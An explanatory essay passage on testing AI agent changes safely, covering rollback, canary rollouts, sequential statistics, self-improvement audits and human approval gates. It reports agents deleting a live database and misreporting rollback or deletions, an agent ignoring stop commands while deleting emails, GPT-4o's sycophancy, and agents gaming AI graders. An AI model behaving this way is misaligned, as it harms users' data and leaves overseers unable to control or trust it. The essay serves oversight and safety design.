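An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) calls the loss permanent, but Lemkin's statement that the rollback worked is much better evidence. He may still have lost some recent work, because Replit's rollback discards all changes made after the chosen checkpoint, and he certainly didn't get back the time he spent on the problem. SFist (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered him a refund, but that didn't restore any lost work or time.

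Replit then began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system, and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation is probably the most useful of these changes, because an agent without access to the live database can't delete it.

The agent's mistake about rollback could have done more harm than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have rebuilt the database by hand or written over the copy that saved him. Agents can also be wrong about whether a deletion worked. In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to provoke misbehavior in agents that had email accounts and their own computers. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues report in *Agents of Chaos* that agents sometimes said they had deleted confidential information when it was still accessible. One researcher asked an agent to delete an email containing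 a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so with her approval it reset its whole email setup and lost access to its mail.

A team should test the undo instead of asking the agent whether it works. The team can make a harmless change to a copy of the system, restore the old version, and compare the two. It should repeat this in every environment it uses. Waghmare and Sufi found that reopening a closed browser tab recovered an unsaved plain-text draft in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested but lost it in Safari.

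The person who decides whether to roll back also needs to see what a rollback can't reverse. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a screen that previews which steps the software would restore and marks the ones it can't. For the heating test, the screen might list 40,000 settings to restore, 212 that residents have since changed, and the number of homes that have been cold for more than an hour.

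### What stays in people and data

Even a perfect rollback doesn't undo what happened while the change was live. Wang and Qi tested three changes to their airline agent on 50 tasks each and found that, beyond ordinary variation, a change altered the outcome of 17% of tasks. Across all three changes, 20 outcomes went from success to failure and 18 went the other way, so the average barely moved. If the customers had been real, some would not have received a booking or a refund, and restoring the old instructions would not have helped them. Lonkar (2026) acknowledges the same limit in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, which proposes a set of statistical checks for agents that update themselves.

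Leaked information is the clearest case of a lasting effect. A company can delete a message from its server, but it can't make the recipients forget it or find every copy. If the heating AI works out when each household is usually empty and sends the list to a contractor, restoring the AI's old configuration doesn't help the people on the list. The utility can only prevent such a leak, either by not letting the AI make the list or by blocking every route it could use to send it.

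Beliefs may also outlast a test. Some members of the Reddit forum changed their minds after reading a comment from an invented person, and no one can restore their earlier opinions. As a compensating action, the researchers could tell them that the person was invented and correct any false claims. This may work well for a simple factual error, but it is less likely to work for someone who has forgotten the comment and remembers only being convinced. On average the effect may be small, as it was in Kalla's eight-week chatbot experiment.

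Habits can persist for practical reasons. After several chilly evenings, a resident might buy an electric fan heater and keep using it once the test is over. Even after the utility restored every thermostat, evening peak demand would be higher than before, and some homes would have a new fire risk. To look for such effects, the utility could return everyone to normal settings but keep comparing the two randomly assigned groups for another month or two. Any remaining difference is probably a lasting effect of the test. This method needs no further intervention, but it can detect only common effects on things the utility measures.

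The effects of a test may also persist in the AI through its training data. If it recorded a frail woman as comfortable because she left her thermostat alone, when she was too ill to adjust it, the next version trains on that record and chooses deeper heating cuts for other homes like hers the following winter. This happens even though the utility has turned her heating back up.

To reverse this, the utility has to keep a copy of the model from before the test and label every record the test produced, so that it can either restore the old model or train a new one without those records. Other software, such as a program that forecasts demand for the whole network, may also have learned from the results, so the utility needs a list of every model that has used the data.

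### Sorting actions by how far anyone can undo them

Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes, from those that change nothing to those that nobody can reverse. The table lists these classes, with invented examples from the heating test and safeguards that combine their recommendations with the methods above.

| How far people can undo the action | Heating example | Example elsewhere | Safeguard |
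|---|---|---|---|
| There is nothing to undo | Reading a thermostat | Previewing a change to a file | Read-only access, with a block on sending the data elsewhere |
| They can restore the earlier state exactly | Editing a schedule that no thermostat uses yet | Editing a private file | A confirmed copy of the old version, and protection for later edits |
| They can compensate at a known, limited cost | Charging a household too much | Booking a refundable ticket | A compensating action prepared in advance, and a limit on total cost |
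| Recovery is difficult or needs outside help | Cooling a healthy person's home | Changing who can access an account | Approval for each action, a tested recovery procedure, and someone available to carry it out |
| They can't undo or compensate for it | Making a frail resident ill | Publishing private data or deleting the only copy of a file | No action by the AI alone; remove its access, or hold the action until a person has decided |

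An action belongs in the class of its worst effect. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to the physical world in the fourth class, so a thermostat command belongs there, even though it may look restorable to a programmer because the old setting is one number in a database. If a frail person lives in the home, the command belongs in the fifth class. A utility that doesn't know who lives there should assume the worse class. Waghmare and Sufi's software similarly treats any action it doesn't recognise as irreversible.

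The classes still depend a good deal on judgement. Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft ratings with an AI's help and agreed with 75. He rated 67 of the others as harder to undo, partly because he made different assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could repair it. A team that sorts its own actions should write down its assumptions beside each rating, since a new contractor or a changed backup schedule can make them false.

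## Widening exposure in stages and deciding when to stop

When a team can't fully undo the effects of a change, it can at least use a canary stage to limit how many people receive the change before anyone knows what it does. This works well for common faults that appear quickly, such as crashes, but much less well for rare or slow harms, which may not show up in a small group. It also can't catch a harm that nobody measures.

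### From frozen candidate to permanent adoption

Lonkar proposes four stages for changes an AI agent makes to itself. The agent writes a candidate, and the team freezes it so that nobody, including the agent, can alter it. An audit then tests the candidate on fresh cases. If it passes, it enters a canary stage with limited reach, and if it passes again, it becomes the permanent configuration. If it fails at any stage, the old configuration stays in place. Lonkar calls this a two-phase commitment because passing the audit doesn't make the change permanent.

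If the agent could adjust its change during the canary stage, people would receive a version the audit had never examined. Lonkar therefore generally treats each adjusted version as a new candidate. A heating AI that refined its schedule every night would have to go through the audit again every morning, losing much of the speed that makes such an agent attractive.

To pass the audit, a candidate must improve at least one chosen measure by a worthwhile margin, worsen no protected measure by more than a set amount, and satisfy every mandatory rule, such as a limit on data access. The team fixes these conditions before it sees any results.

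Lonkar compares each candidate's protected measures with those of a fixed reference version, because comparing them only with the previous version's would let small losses add up. If each new schedule could make the coldest bedrooms 0.1 °C colder than the last, twenty accepted schedules could make them 2 °C colder. The team can replace the reference version only after a separate test and must keep a running total of the losses it has allowed.

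The audit also has to check the grader, human or AI, because an agent may learn a writing style that an AI grader scores highly. Lonkar simulated a grader that made harmful changes look beneficial. Without a correction, at least one harmful change passed in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns of ten candidates each. When the audit first compared the grader with a trusted reference, none passed. But when that comparison used unrepresentative cases, harmful changes passed in all 3,000 campaigns. Lonkar hasn't tried the method on a real agent, and it needs a lot of data. In one illustration, the first candidate needs about 85,000 scored cases for each measure, and the hundredth about 232,000, because later candidates must meet a stricter standard.

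During the canary stage, a team can limit which users receive the change, what share of requests it handles, which tools and data it can use, how many actions it takes, how long it runs and how much it spends. An agent that only summarises documents may need only a limit on its share of requests. For an agent that alters records or triggers actions elsewhere, Lonkar suggests shadow mode or approval of each action instead. The table applies these limits to the heating test, with invented figures based on the broad consent agreement described earlier.

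| Stage | Homes affected | What the AI may do | Duration | Number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | None | Write one schedule, which the team then freezes | Until the freeze | No thermostat commands |
| Audit | None; past records and the building model only | Nothing; separate software runs the audit | Until the planned number of cases is complete | No thermostat commands |
| Canary | 500 homes, then 6,000 | Lower settings by up to 1 °C, with no access to billing or customer messages | Two weeks at each size, then four weeks of follow-up | One cut of up to an hour per evening, on two evenings a week |
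| Permanent | Every home that has agreed | The same | Until the end of winter | The same |

The canary stage also needs a written condition for stopping and someone with the authority to stop it. Otherwise the team may see a worrying result and spend days debating whether it is a reason to stop.

### What a small canary can miss

Suppose the utility skipped its questionnaire and tried the original proposal, a 1.5 °C cut for two hours, on randomly chosen homes. The cut makes someone ill in a share *p* of households, so the chance that a canary of *n* households contains at least one case is

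1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 1 in 2,000, the results are:

| Households in the canary | Chance of at least one case | Households expected to be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 22% | 0.25 |
| 2,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 6,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 200,000 (everyone) | almost certain | 100 |

If the cut harms 1 household in 2,000, a canary of 500 would probably contain no cases. That would not show the cut was safe, because a canary of 500 would have a 5% chance of containing no cases even if the cut harmed 1 household in 167, or about 1,200 households at full scale. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the utility needs a canary of about 6,000 households, which is roughly three divided by the rate of harm. About three of those households would be harmed, which is far fewer than the 100 harmed at full scale but still serious for the people in them.

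Even if the canary contains a case, the utility may not recognise it, because people fall ill every winter whether or not their heating changes. Suppose, for illustration, that a chest illness sends someone to hospital in 1 household in 200 during the weeks of the test. Among 6,000 households, the utility would expect about 30 such illnesses without the cut and 33 with it. The ordinary number could easily be 25 one winter and 36 the next, so nobody could detect the extra three from the total.

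A randomly chosen comparison group doesn't solve this problem. At these rates, the utility would need about 260,000 households in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard one-sided test. It has only 200,000 altogether, so it could make 100 households ill without detecting the harm in its own statistics.

The utility can do better by watching for an earlier and more common sign of danger. If the cut left a bedroom dangerously cold in 1 home in 100, a canary of 300 homes would have a 95% chance of including at least one such home, and a sensor could report it before anyone became ill. The utility could also have a nurse review each hospital admission, since a single case with a clear history may be more informative than a total. Neither method replaces asking doctors and residents first, so the canary stage should serve only to catch harms that those checks missed.

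Averages can also hide a harm that is less rare. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes this problem at Netflix, where engineers track the delay between pressing play and the start of a film. A new version might leave the average delay unchanged while making a few viewers wait much longer, often those whose connections were already slow.

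Lindon and colleagues therefore compare the whole range of delays. If F(x) is the share of viewers who wait no longer than x, the new version is no worse only if

F_new(x) ≥ F_old(x) for every x

This catches many problems that an average hides, but it still needs enough people to detect rare ones. With 6,000 observations, the simplest version of the method estimates each share to within about 1.8 percentage points, while an illness in 1 household in 2,000 changes the share by only 0.05 points.

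### Looking at the results more than once

Teams running experiments often calculate a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Many call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%. When there is no real difference, this rule wrongly signals one 5% of the time, provided that the team looks at the results only once, at a time chosen in advance.

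If the utility checks its results every morning for two weeks and stops at the first one significant at the 5% level, it has 14 chances to mistake random variation for a real effect. If the 14 results were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be about 51%. The true figure is lower because each morning's data include the previous days' data, but it is still well above 5%.

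*Always Valid Inference* (2015) found that repeatedly checking results raised the false positive rate to more than twice the intended level by 10,000 observations. If data collection and checking continue indefinitely, a false positive is certain. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) describes a simulated survey experiment in which nothing had any effect. Checking ordinary p-values after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500, produced far too many false positives.

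Sequential tests account for repeated looks at the data. In a group-sequential test, the team plans a few looks in advance and requires stronger evidence at each one. An anytime-valid test lets the team look after every observation and stop at any point. In the same simulated survey, an anytime-valid test kept the false positive rate below 5%.

A series of bets shows how an anytime-valid test works. Suppose the utility randomly divides its canary homes into two equal groups, lowers the heating in one group, and records an alert whenever a bedroom gets dangerously cold. If lowering the heating makes no difference, each alert is equally likely to come from either group. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and, before each alert, bets half of their current money at even odds that the alert will come from the group with lowered heating. A correct guess multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5,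 and a wrong one by 0.5.

If the cut makes no difference, the game is fair and the gambler's money isn't expected to grow. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses the general rule that the chance of the money in such a game ever reaching 1/α is at most α. With α at 5%, the utility stops when the gambler has 20 units, and the false-alarm rate stays at or below 5% however often anyone checks the results. Eight alerts in a row from homes with the cut would be enough to stop, since they would bring the gambler to 1.5⁸, or about 25.6 units.

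This freedom requires more evidence. If the utility planned a single look after five alerts, five in a row from the homes with the cut would be enough, because that would happen by chance only 1 time in 32. The anytime-valid test needs eight in a row, but it lets the utility stop early when the harm is large. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops a test of this kind for counts of events such as software errors, so that engineers can end a bad canary release quickly.

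Lindon and colleagues found that Netflix's developers often repeated tests designed to be run once, to catch faults early. The researchers also added a rule for ending a test when any remaining difference is too small to matter. Without this rule, a test of a harmless change could run indefinitely. The rule gives developers a maximum sample size, which helps them plan the test.

Netflix has good reason to limit false alarms, because each one takes up an engineer's time and delays a release. In the heating test, a false alarm returns some homes to their normal temperature, while a missed alarm may put someone in hospital. The utility should therefore accept weaker evidence for stopping the test than for widening it. It should also set some rules that don't depend on statistics, such as pausing the whole test if any resident becomes seriously ill and nobody can rule out the cold as a cause.

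### False wins from many proposals

A useless change will sometimes pass even a properly run test. If the heating AI tests 40 useless schedules a week, and each has a 5% chance of passing a one-sided test for improvement, about two will pass. The chance that at least one will pass in any week is 87%. After a year, the utility would have adopted about 100 useless schedules.

The share of wins that are false depends on how many good ideas the agent proposes and how often the tests detect them. Suppose it also proposes ten good schedules each week. If the tests detect half of them, there are five true wins and two false ones, so 29% of the wins are false. If the tests are too small and detect only a fifth of them, half of the wins are false. *Ranking by Lifts* (2024) reports similar results from simulations in which 80% of changes had no effect. Without a correction, up to half of the apparent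 discoveries were false.

The simplest correction divides the 5% among all the tests. With 40 tests, each schedule would need a p-value below 0.125%, so many good ones would fail. A less strict approach allows some false wins but limits their share. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) does this for agents that rewrite their own instructions and tools. Its system, TRUST, limits the total error it allows and assigns part of that allowance to each candidate.

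For example, if the budget is 10% and there are ten rounds, the first candidate might receive 1%, which means the gambler in the bet described above would have to turn 1 unit into 100. If the system accepts that candidate, the gambler might need to reach only 50 for the next one, because one false win would then be half of the accepted changes rather than all of them. An AI helps decide how much of the budget each candidate receives, but it must do so before seeing that candidate's results.

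When agents kept every change that raised their scores, on average 45.59% of the accepted changes were actually worse than the versions they replaced. TRUST reduced this to 2.78% and achieved higher final scores than the stricter statistical methods. Gao and colleagues tested TRUST on question-answering and coding problems, where a wrong decision harms nobody and an agent can attempt thousands of tasks.

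*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes of false wins. A system that picks the best of several candidates tends to pick one that scored well partly by luck. Testing in many rounds gives candidates more opportunities to win by chance. An agent that sees its scores on a fixed set of test cases can also fit its later candidates to the peculiarities of those cases.

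Sun and colleagues' system, REUSE, shows the agent only which candidate it accepted, if any, and keeps the scores secret. It also allows for every sequence of decisions the agent might have seen, which makes the standard for acceptance extremely strict. With a total error allowance of 5%, eight candidates per round and two earlier acceptances, each candidate in the tenth round gets an allowance of about two billionths. In experiments on classifying forest land, REUSE made no false promotions, while the share of false promotions reached 20.7% with one of the other methods. REUSE's final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best.

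The team can meet that standard with 10,000 stored examples, but not when studying a rare illness in a few thousand homes. On a live service, it could largely avoid the third cause by testing each new candidate on people who weren't in earlier trials. This gives more trustworthy results but exposes more people to changes that may be useless. The utility would do better to have the AI propose fewer schedules and test each one properly.

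### What clinical trials do differently

Large clinical trials often have a data-monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians who don't run the trial. The committee reviews the results at planned intervals and can see which treatment each group received, while the researchers usually can't. It then recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. Its guidelines may require very strong evidence to stop early because a treatment works, but weaker evidence to stop because it seems harmful. As Zhou and colleagues note, trials can also have a futility limit, at which they stop because the treatment is unlikely to prove effective.

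An agent that runs its own experiments usually has no such independent observer. REUSE hides the scores, which provides some of the separation found in clinical trials, but it has no equivalent of a doctor who reads one patient's notes and notices something strange. A committee that meets every few months couldn't supervise 40 tests a week. The utility could instead have software apply the ordinary stopping limits each day. An independent doctor and statistician could review every serious illness and the combined results before each increase in exposure.

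### When a gain can outweigh a harm

A team also has to decide whether a gain in one measure can make up for a loss in another. Kuaishou's *A/B Agent*, which tests ways of recommending products, uses a formula to compare the results of its trials:

U = Σ wⱼ × gainⱼ − λ × Σ wₖ × lossₖ

The first sum adds up the changes in the main metrics, and the second adds up the falls in the guardrail metrics. A guardrail metric that rises counts as zero. The weights w reflect the importance of each metric, and λ sets how heavily the formula penalises those falls.

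Suppose the utility uses this formula with every weight at 1 and λ at 2. Schedule A reduces peak demand by 6% but also reduces the number of adequately warm bedrooms by 2%, so it scores 6 − 2 × 2 = 2. Schedule B reduces demand by 1.5% and leaves the bedrooms as they were, so it scores 1.5, less than A. If the utility raises λ to 3, A's score falls to zero and B scores higher. But a schedule that reduced demand by 10% with the same loss of warm bedrooms would then score 4, more than B. A large enough gain can outweigh the harm however high the utility sets λ.

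If the utility instead sets a hard limit, rejecting any schedule that reduces the number of adequately warm bedrooms by more than 1%, schedule A fails whether it saves 6% or 60%.

Kuaishou doesn't publish the weights it uses in the score. In the agent's second round, the value of goods sold rose by 2.566%, while all four guardrails fell by a combined 1.37 percentage points. If sales value were the only main metric and every weight were 1, the score would be positive for any λ below about 1.9.

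The formula also multiplies each measured gain or loss by a number between 0 and 1 that reflects confidence in the measurement. This keeps the agent from pursuing lucky gains, but it discounts uncertain losses in the same way. If the utility had only 25% confidence in the 2% loss of warm bedrooms, the loss would count as 0.5%. Rare harms are the hardest to measure, so they would receive the least weight. Lonkar's audit instead rejects a change unless the evidence shows that any loss is within the permitted limit.

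*A/B Agent* does use hard constraints before a trial begins. It removes any strategy that contradicts past evidence or breaks a critical constraint on deployment, however high its overall score. But this screening relies on AI judges' predictions, and once results are measured, the formula again lets gains offset losses. For a safety measure, this is a mistake, because the team should be at least as strict about a harm it has measured as about one it has only predicted.

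Hard limits also block some harmless changes. If a team rejected every change that showed any fall in a guardrail metric, a harmless change would fail on each metric about half the time by chance. With four independent metrics, only one harmless change in 16 would pass. The limit therefore needs some margin, and the test needs enough people to distinguish a real loss from noise. A flexible penalty is reasonable for commercial trade-offs, such as accepting a little less viewing time in return for more sales, but it is a poor way to decide how many bedrooms can be left cold to reduce peak demand.

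### The ChatGPT update that users preferred

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. People, not an AI agent, designed and chose the update, but an agent that relied on the same tests could easily have made the same mistake.

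Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI's engineers prepared many versions of ChatGPT and selected a few that scored well on intelligence and safety for an A/B test. Users preferred the answers of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to agree and to keep the conversation going, but the company released it anyway.

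OpenAI admits that it had no specific test for sycophancy before release, although it had discussed the risk. Its other evaluations mostly looked good. It had also begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Several changes that had each seemed beneficial alone may have combined to make the model sycophantic. An agent that tests each of its proposals alone and then releases the successful ones together runs the same risk.

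A larger A/B test wouldn't have solved the problem, because the test measured whether people liked the model, and people like flattery. More users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. The testers who felt something was off had better evidence, even though they couldn't quantify it.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was behaving badly, and late that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives the number of weekly users as 500 million, so holding the update at 5% of users for a week would have limited it to roughly 25 million people. This would have helped only if somebody had read the complaints, because the metrics OpenAI was watching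 had favoured the update.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI rolled back to a model from late March that was also sycophantic, as chief executive Sam Altman had acknowledged, because the company wanted to keep that model's improvements in maths, science and coding. A team should check that the old version is acceptable before relying on a rollback.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025, including three who died. They don't attribute these cases to the April update, and some began before it. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. That doesn't mean ChatGPT caused their symptoms, but a small A/B test that reports average satisfaction could easily miss serious harm to such a small share of users.

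OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy, let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good, and sometimes add an early opt-in test. All three changes are sensible, but the second matters most because the company had a warning before the release and decided that the metrics outweighed it.

### Harms that arrive late

Each stage has to last long enough for the harm to appear. Suppose only a third of the illnesses caused by the heating cut become known within a week. If the utility watches its 6,000 canary homes for only a week, it should expect to hear of one case instead of three, and its chance of hearing of at least one falls from 95% to 63%. It could restore the original chance by including about 18,000 homes or by waiting longer. Waiting is better because it doesn't expose anyone else.

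A cut that is harmless during a canary in a mild November may be dangerous in January, when the draughtiest homes cool much faster. The utility should either repeat the canary in colder weather or limit the permanent schedule to outdoor temperatures it has tested.

Slow harms are harder to trace when an AI runs trials in quick succession. If the AI tries a new schedule on the same homes every week and an illness takes three weeks to appear, the cause could be any of the last few schedules. The utility could give each schedule its own group of homes, or leave enough time between trials for late effects to appear. Either would slow the AI down, but without them it could attribute illnesses to the wrong schedule.

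### Effects that spread between groups

An A/B test normally assumes that what happens to one group doesn't affect the other. *A/B Agent* notes that different parts of Kuaishou's business compete for limited space in the app, so promoting one may reduce another's results. Shoppers also compete for the same goods. If a new recommendation leads one group to buy the last 100 kettles, the other group's sales fall because none are left, which makes the recommendation look more effective than it is.

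The same kind of effect can hide a harm in a block of flats. If the utility lowers the heating in a few flats, heat from neighbouring flats comes through the walls and keeps the rooms from cooling much. Once the utility lowers the heating in every flat, the rooms lose that extra heat and get colder than they did in the canary.

Some harms appear only at full scale. A canary of 6,000 homes is 3% of the utility's customers, so a street with 100 enrolled homes would have about three in the test. If each electric heating system draws an extra 2 kW when the cut ends, the street's cable would carry an extra 6 kW during the canary but 200 kW after full release. The canary could go perfectly even if the cable could not carry the larger load.

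The utility could test whole streets instead of scattered homes, after engineers had calculated that the cables could handle the load. This would reveal effects between neighbours, but homes on the same street share weather, buildings and cables, so 6,000 homes on 60 streets provide much less independent evidence than 6,000 scattered ones. Lonkar similarly warns against treating related cases as separate.

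The utility also needs alarms that don't depend on comparing the groups. If the returning load causes an outage across a whole neighbourhood, homes there lose power whether or not their heating was cut, so comparing the groups shows no difference.

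## Deciding what a human must authorise

A test needs someone to decide whether it may start, as well as rules for stopping it if it goes badly. An authorisation gate is a point that a test cannot pass until a named person approves it. Naming the person matters because a team can approve a proposal that none of its members has read. But the more requests a person has to review, the less attention each one gets, and users of AI agents already approve nearly all the requests they receive.

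### Where to put a gate

The earliest point for human approval is when the AI has only a hypothesis, such as "homes that rarely override the thermostat will accept a deeper cut". A doctor could reject this in five minutes, because those homes may include the frailest residents. But a hypothesis leaves out most details of the test, so approving it doesn't show that the test will be safe.

At the design gate, a reviewer checks the written plan: which homes will be included, how large the cut will be, what the utility will measure and when it will stop the test. The reviewer can catch a missing safeguard at this stage, but checking a plan properly takes much longer than reading an idea.

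Approval at first exposure is the last chance to prevent harm rather than limit it. The approver checks that the version about to run is the one somebody reviewed, that the residents have agreed, and that the rollback works. Circumstances may also have changed since the design was approved: a schedule that was reasonable in October may not be if the forecast is now −8 °C.

Before each expansion of the test, the approver has results from real homes and can ask what will change at a larger scale, such as the load on a street's cable. The approval step before permanent adoption can catch harms that develop slowly, but it comes too late to protect the people in the test.

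### Four ways to divide the decisions

Suppose the heating AI writes 40 proposals a week and a careful review takes 45 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 30 hours. If the reviewer has only ten hours a week, the utility must either cut each review to 15 minutes or let the backlog grow by about 27 proposals a week. With a hypothesis gate, where the reviewer spends five minutes on each idea and rejects half of them before the full review, the total falls to about 18 hours, still more than the ten available.

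The table compares approval of every proposal with three lighter arrangements, using invented figures for the heating test.

| What a person must do | Review time per week | What it catches | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every proposal | 30 hours | Anything a careful reader could notice in advance | Whatever a tired reader misses |
| Approve proposals outside a pre-agreed range, and read a sample of the rest | 7.5 hours | Proposals that exceed the limits | Faults that no limit describes |
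| Approve only irreversible or high-impact steps | 0 to 30 hours, depending on how the utility sorts them | Dangers that somebody recognised when sorting | Dangers sorted as minor |
| Veto proposals afterwards | About 3 hours | Repeated faults and patterns across tests | The first harm from each proposal |

The pre-agreed range could be the one in the broad consent agreement, which limits how deep, long and frequent the cuts may be. If 34 of the 40 proposals fall within it, the reviewer spends 4.5 hours reading the other six and another three hours reading four chosen at random from the 34.

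The remaining 30 schedules go to homes without a person reading them. One of them might concentrate its cuts on people who never complain, and no temperature limit would prevent that. If 1 in 100 schedules within the range has such a fault, the AI produces one about every three weeks, and the random sample misses it roughly seven times out of eight.

Steps that are each acceptable can add up to something forbidden, as with the agent that nearly posted a secret key in a chat channel. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals but asks to send a file built from raw invoice data. In the heating test, three schedules might each respect the limit of two cold evenings a week, but a home included in all three would have six. The software should therefore apply the limit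 to each home, not each schedule.

The rules people set in advance may also settle very little. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things.

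The rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to 10.9 per person, but they also reduced protection. People who had set rules blocked about 40% of unwanted actions, compared with about 60% for people who judged every action. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", so participants still had to make those decisions during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Perhaps they felt that setting rules had already dealt with the danger, but the reason can't be determined from the study. Yan also added people to the rules group after the initial random assignment, which slightly weakens the comparison. The result is still a good reason for a doctor and an engineer to fix numerical limits before winter, rather than write a range full of exceptions for someone to consider later.

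Requiring approval only for dangerous steps depends on recognising which steps are dangerous. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Software would block the worst actions, allow the harmless ones, and send the rest to a person. If the utility sorted its 40 proposals by whether it could restore the thermostat setting, all of them would count as reversible, and nobody would review the cut that makes 100 households ill. If it sorted them by the worst effect they could have on a resident it knew nothing about, all 40 would need approval.

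Software can make the same mistakes at a much larger scale. Yan built a classifier that sorts agents' tools by their consequences. In a simulation, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a user's "never" rule should have blocked. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents using its models appeared irreversible, which suggests this arrangement would need few approvals. But an AI rated each action on its own, so it could easily have missed harm that built up over several steps.

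If a person can veto tests afterwards, reading a five-minute summary of each of the 40 tests takes only about three hours. This suits changes like a new order of search results, which a company can reverse before they matter much. A veto comes too late for a two-hour heating cut, which is over before anyone reads the summary.

A person can also watch an agent and interrupt it while it works. Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent, Claude Code, interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, and interprets this as active monitoring. The Decoder is more sceptical, noting that experienced users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often. The reasons for interrupting support that caution. The most common was to supply missing information or corrections (32%), followed by stopping an agent that was slow or doing too much (17%), and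 none of the five reasons listed was to prevent harm.

A veto also has to work when the agent ignores it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. The utility's stop button should therefore cut off the AI's access to the thermostats instead of sending the AI a message.

### How often people approve without looking

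Most figures on approval come from companies that sell coding agents, which ask permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so these high rates don't prove that users are careless.

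For an Anthropic experiment on dangerous commands, a research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

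Anthropic used this result to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers also had no project of their own at risk, so a developer protecting a live database would probably be more careful. But low stakes don't explain why the testers did so much worse after many requests. The utility should expect the same problem if it asks one engineer to approve every thermostat command.

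Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some of the rejected plans probably reflect users' preferences rather than concerns about danger, but the difference suggests that people think more carefully when they are deciding on a whole task. On this evidence, a utility would get better scrutiny by asking people to approve six written designs than 600 individual commands.

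Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approval switched off altogether. In its data from late 2025 and early 2026, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40%.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request contained too little information. Some reports involved both problems. All 290 reports describe mishandled files, so they can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

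A reviewer's approval of the last 200 proposals may not justify removing a gate. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. The utility could measure its reviewer's attention by adding to the queue each week one deliberately dangerous proposal that separate software would block even if the reviewer approved it. After a year, the utility could count how many of about 50 such proposals the reviewer had caught.

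### When experts defer to a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. It matters at an authorisation step because the AI usually supplies both the proposal and the reasons to approve it.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers invented the suggestions, so the experiment measures trust in supposed AI advice, not the performance of a real product. The result is still worrying for anyone who approves an AI system's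 proposals, because they would see a series of good proposals before the first bad one.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a milder effect among pathology experts judging whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, an expert dropped a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice. In another 29, the AI's advice corrected a mistake. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right, so it isn't directly comparable with the fall among the radiologists. Time pressure didn't make experts drop correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the errors larger.

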